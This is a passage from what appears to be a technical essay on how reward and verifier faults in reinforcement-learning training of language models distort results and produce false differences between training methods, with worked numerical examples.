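The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy with fixed features. Exact gradients matter in the example because they include the best response even when the policy hardly ever produces it, whereas GRPO has to sample it. If the policy produced the best response with probability 0.01, only about 8 percent of groups of eight rollouts would contain it. If the mediocre response earned nothing, all the other groups would have equal rewards, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

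A bug that removes partial credit could help if the policy sometimes finds complete solutions. In experiments with verifiable rewards, Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can hurt when the policy is much more likely to produce partly correct responses than fully correct ones. But a team can't tell whether a bug it doesn't know about has this effect, and it could get the same benefit by removing partial credit deliberately.

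### False differences between methods

A reward fault can ruin an experiment even if it doesn't make the trained model worse. Suppose a team compares two training methods, but an old configuration file makes only the new method's run use the original MBPP tests. Based on Zhang's figures, the new method's training reward would be more than 8 points higher, while its held-out accuracy would be about the same. Most of the faults planted in Gou and Lu's control tasks also did little visible damage but changed the results that a comparison would use.

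Held-out accuracy can mislead as well. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting a rule-based verifier's natural false negatives raised a policy's accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 percent. If a new method ran with the corrected verifier and its baseline with the old one, the method would appear better by about that much even if the two algorithms were identical. Other training settings can also distort results. In one study of random errors, noise lowered accuracy by up to 30.7 points, but training ran without the limit on update size. In a short test, restoring the limit raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so some of the apparent loss from noise may have come from removing it.

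Identical reward code can affect two training methods differently. Suppose both methods solve 60 percent of problems, but one teaches the policy to write a fifth of its correct answers as fractions that the verifier rejects. That policy's logged accuracy would be 48 percent. Rescoring both sets of rollouts with an independent verifier would correct the logged accuracy, but the false negatives would already have changed what the policy learned. To compare the methods fairly, a team would have to fix the verifier and train both again.
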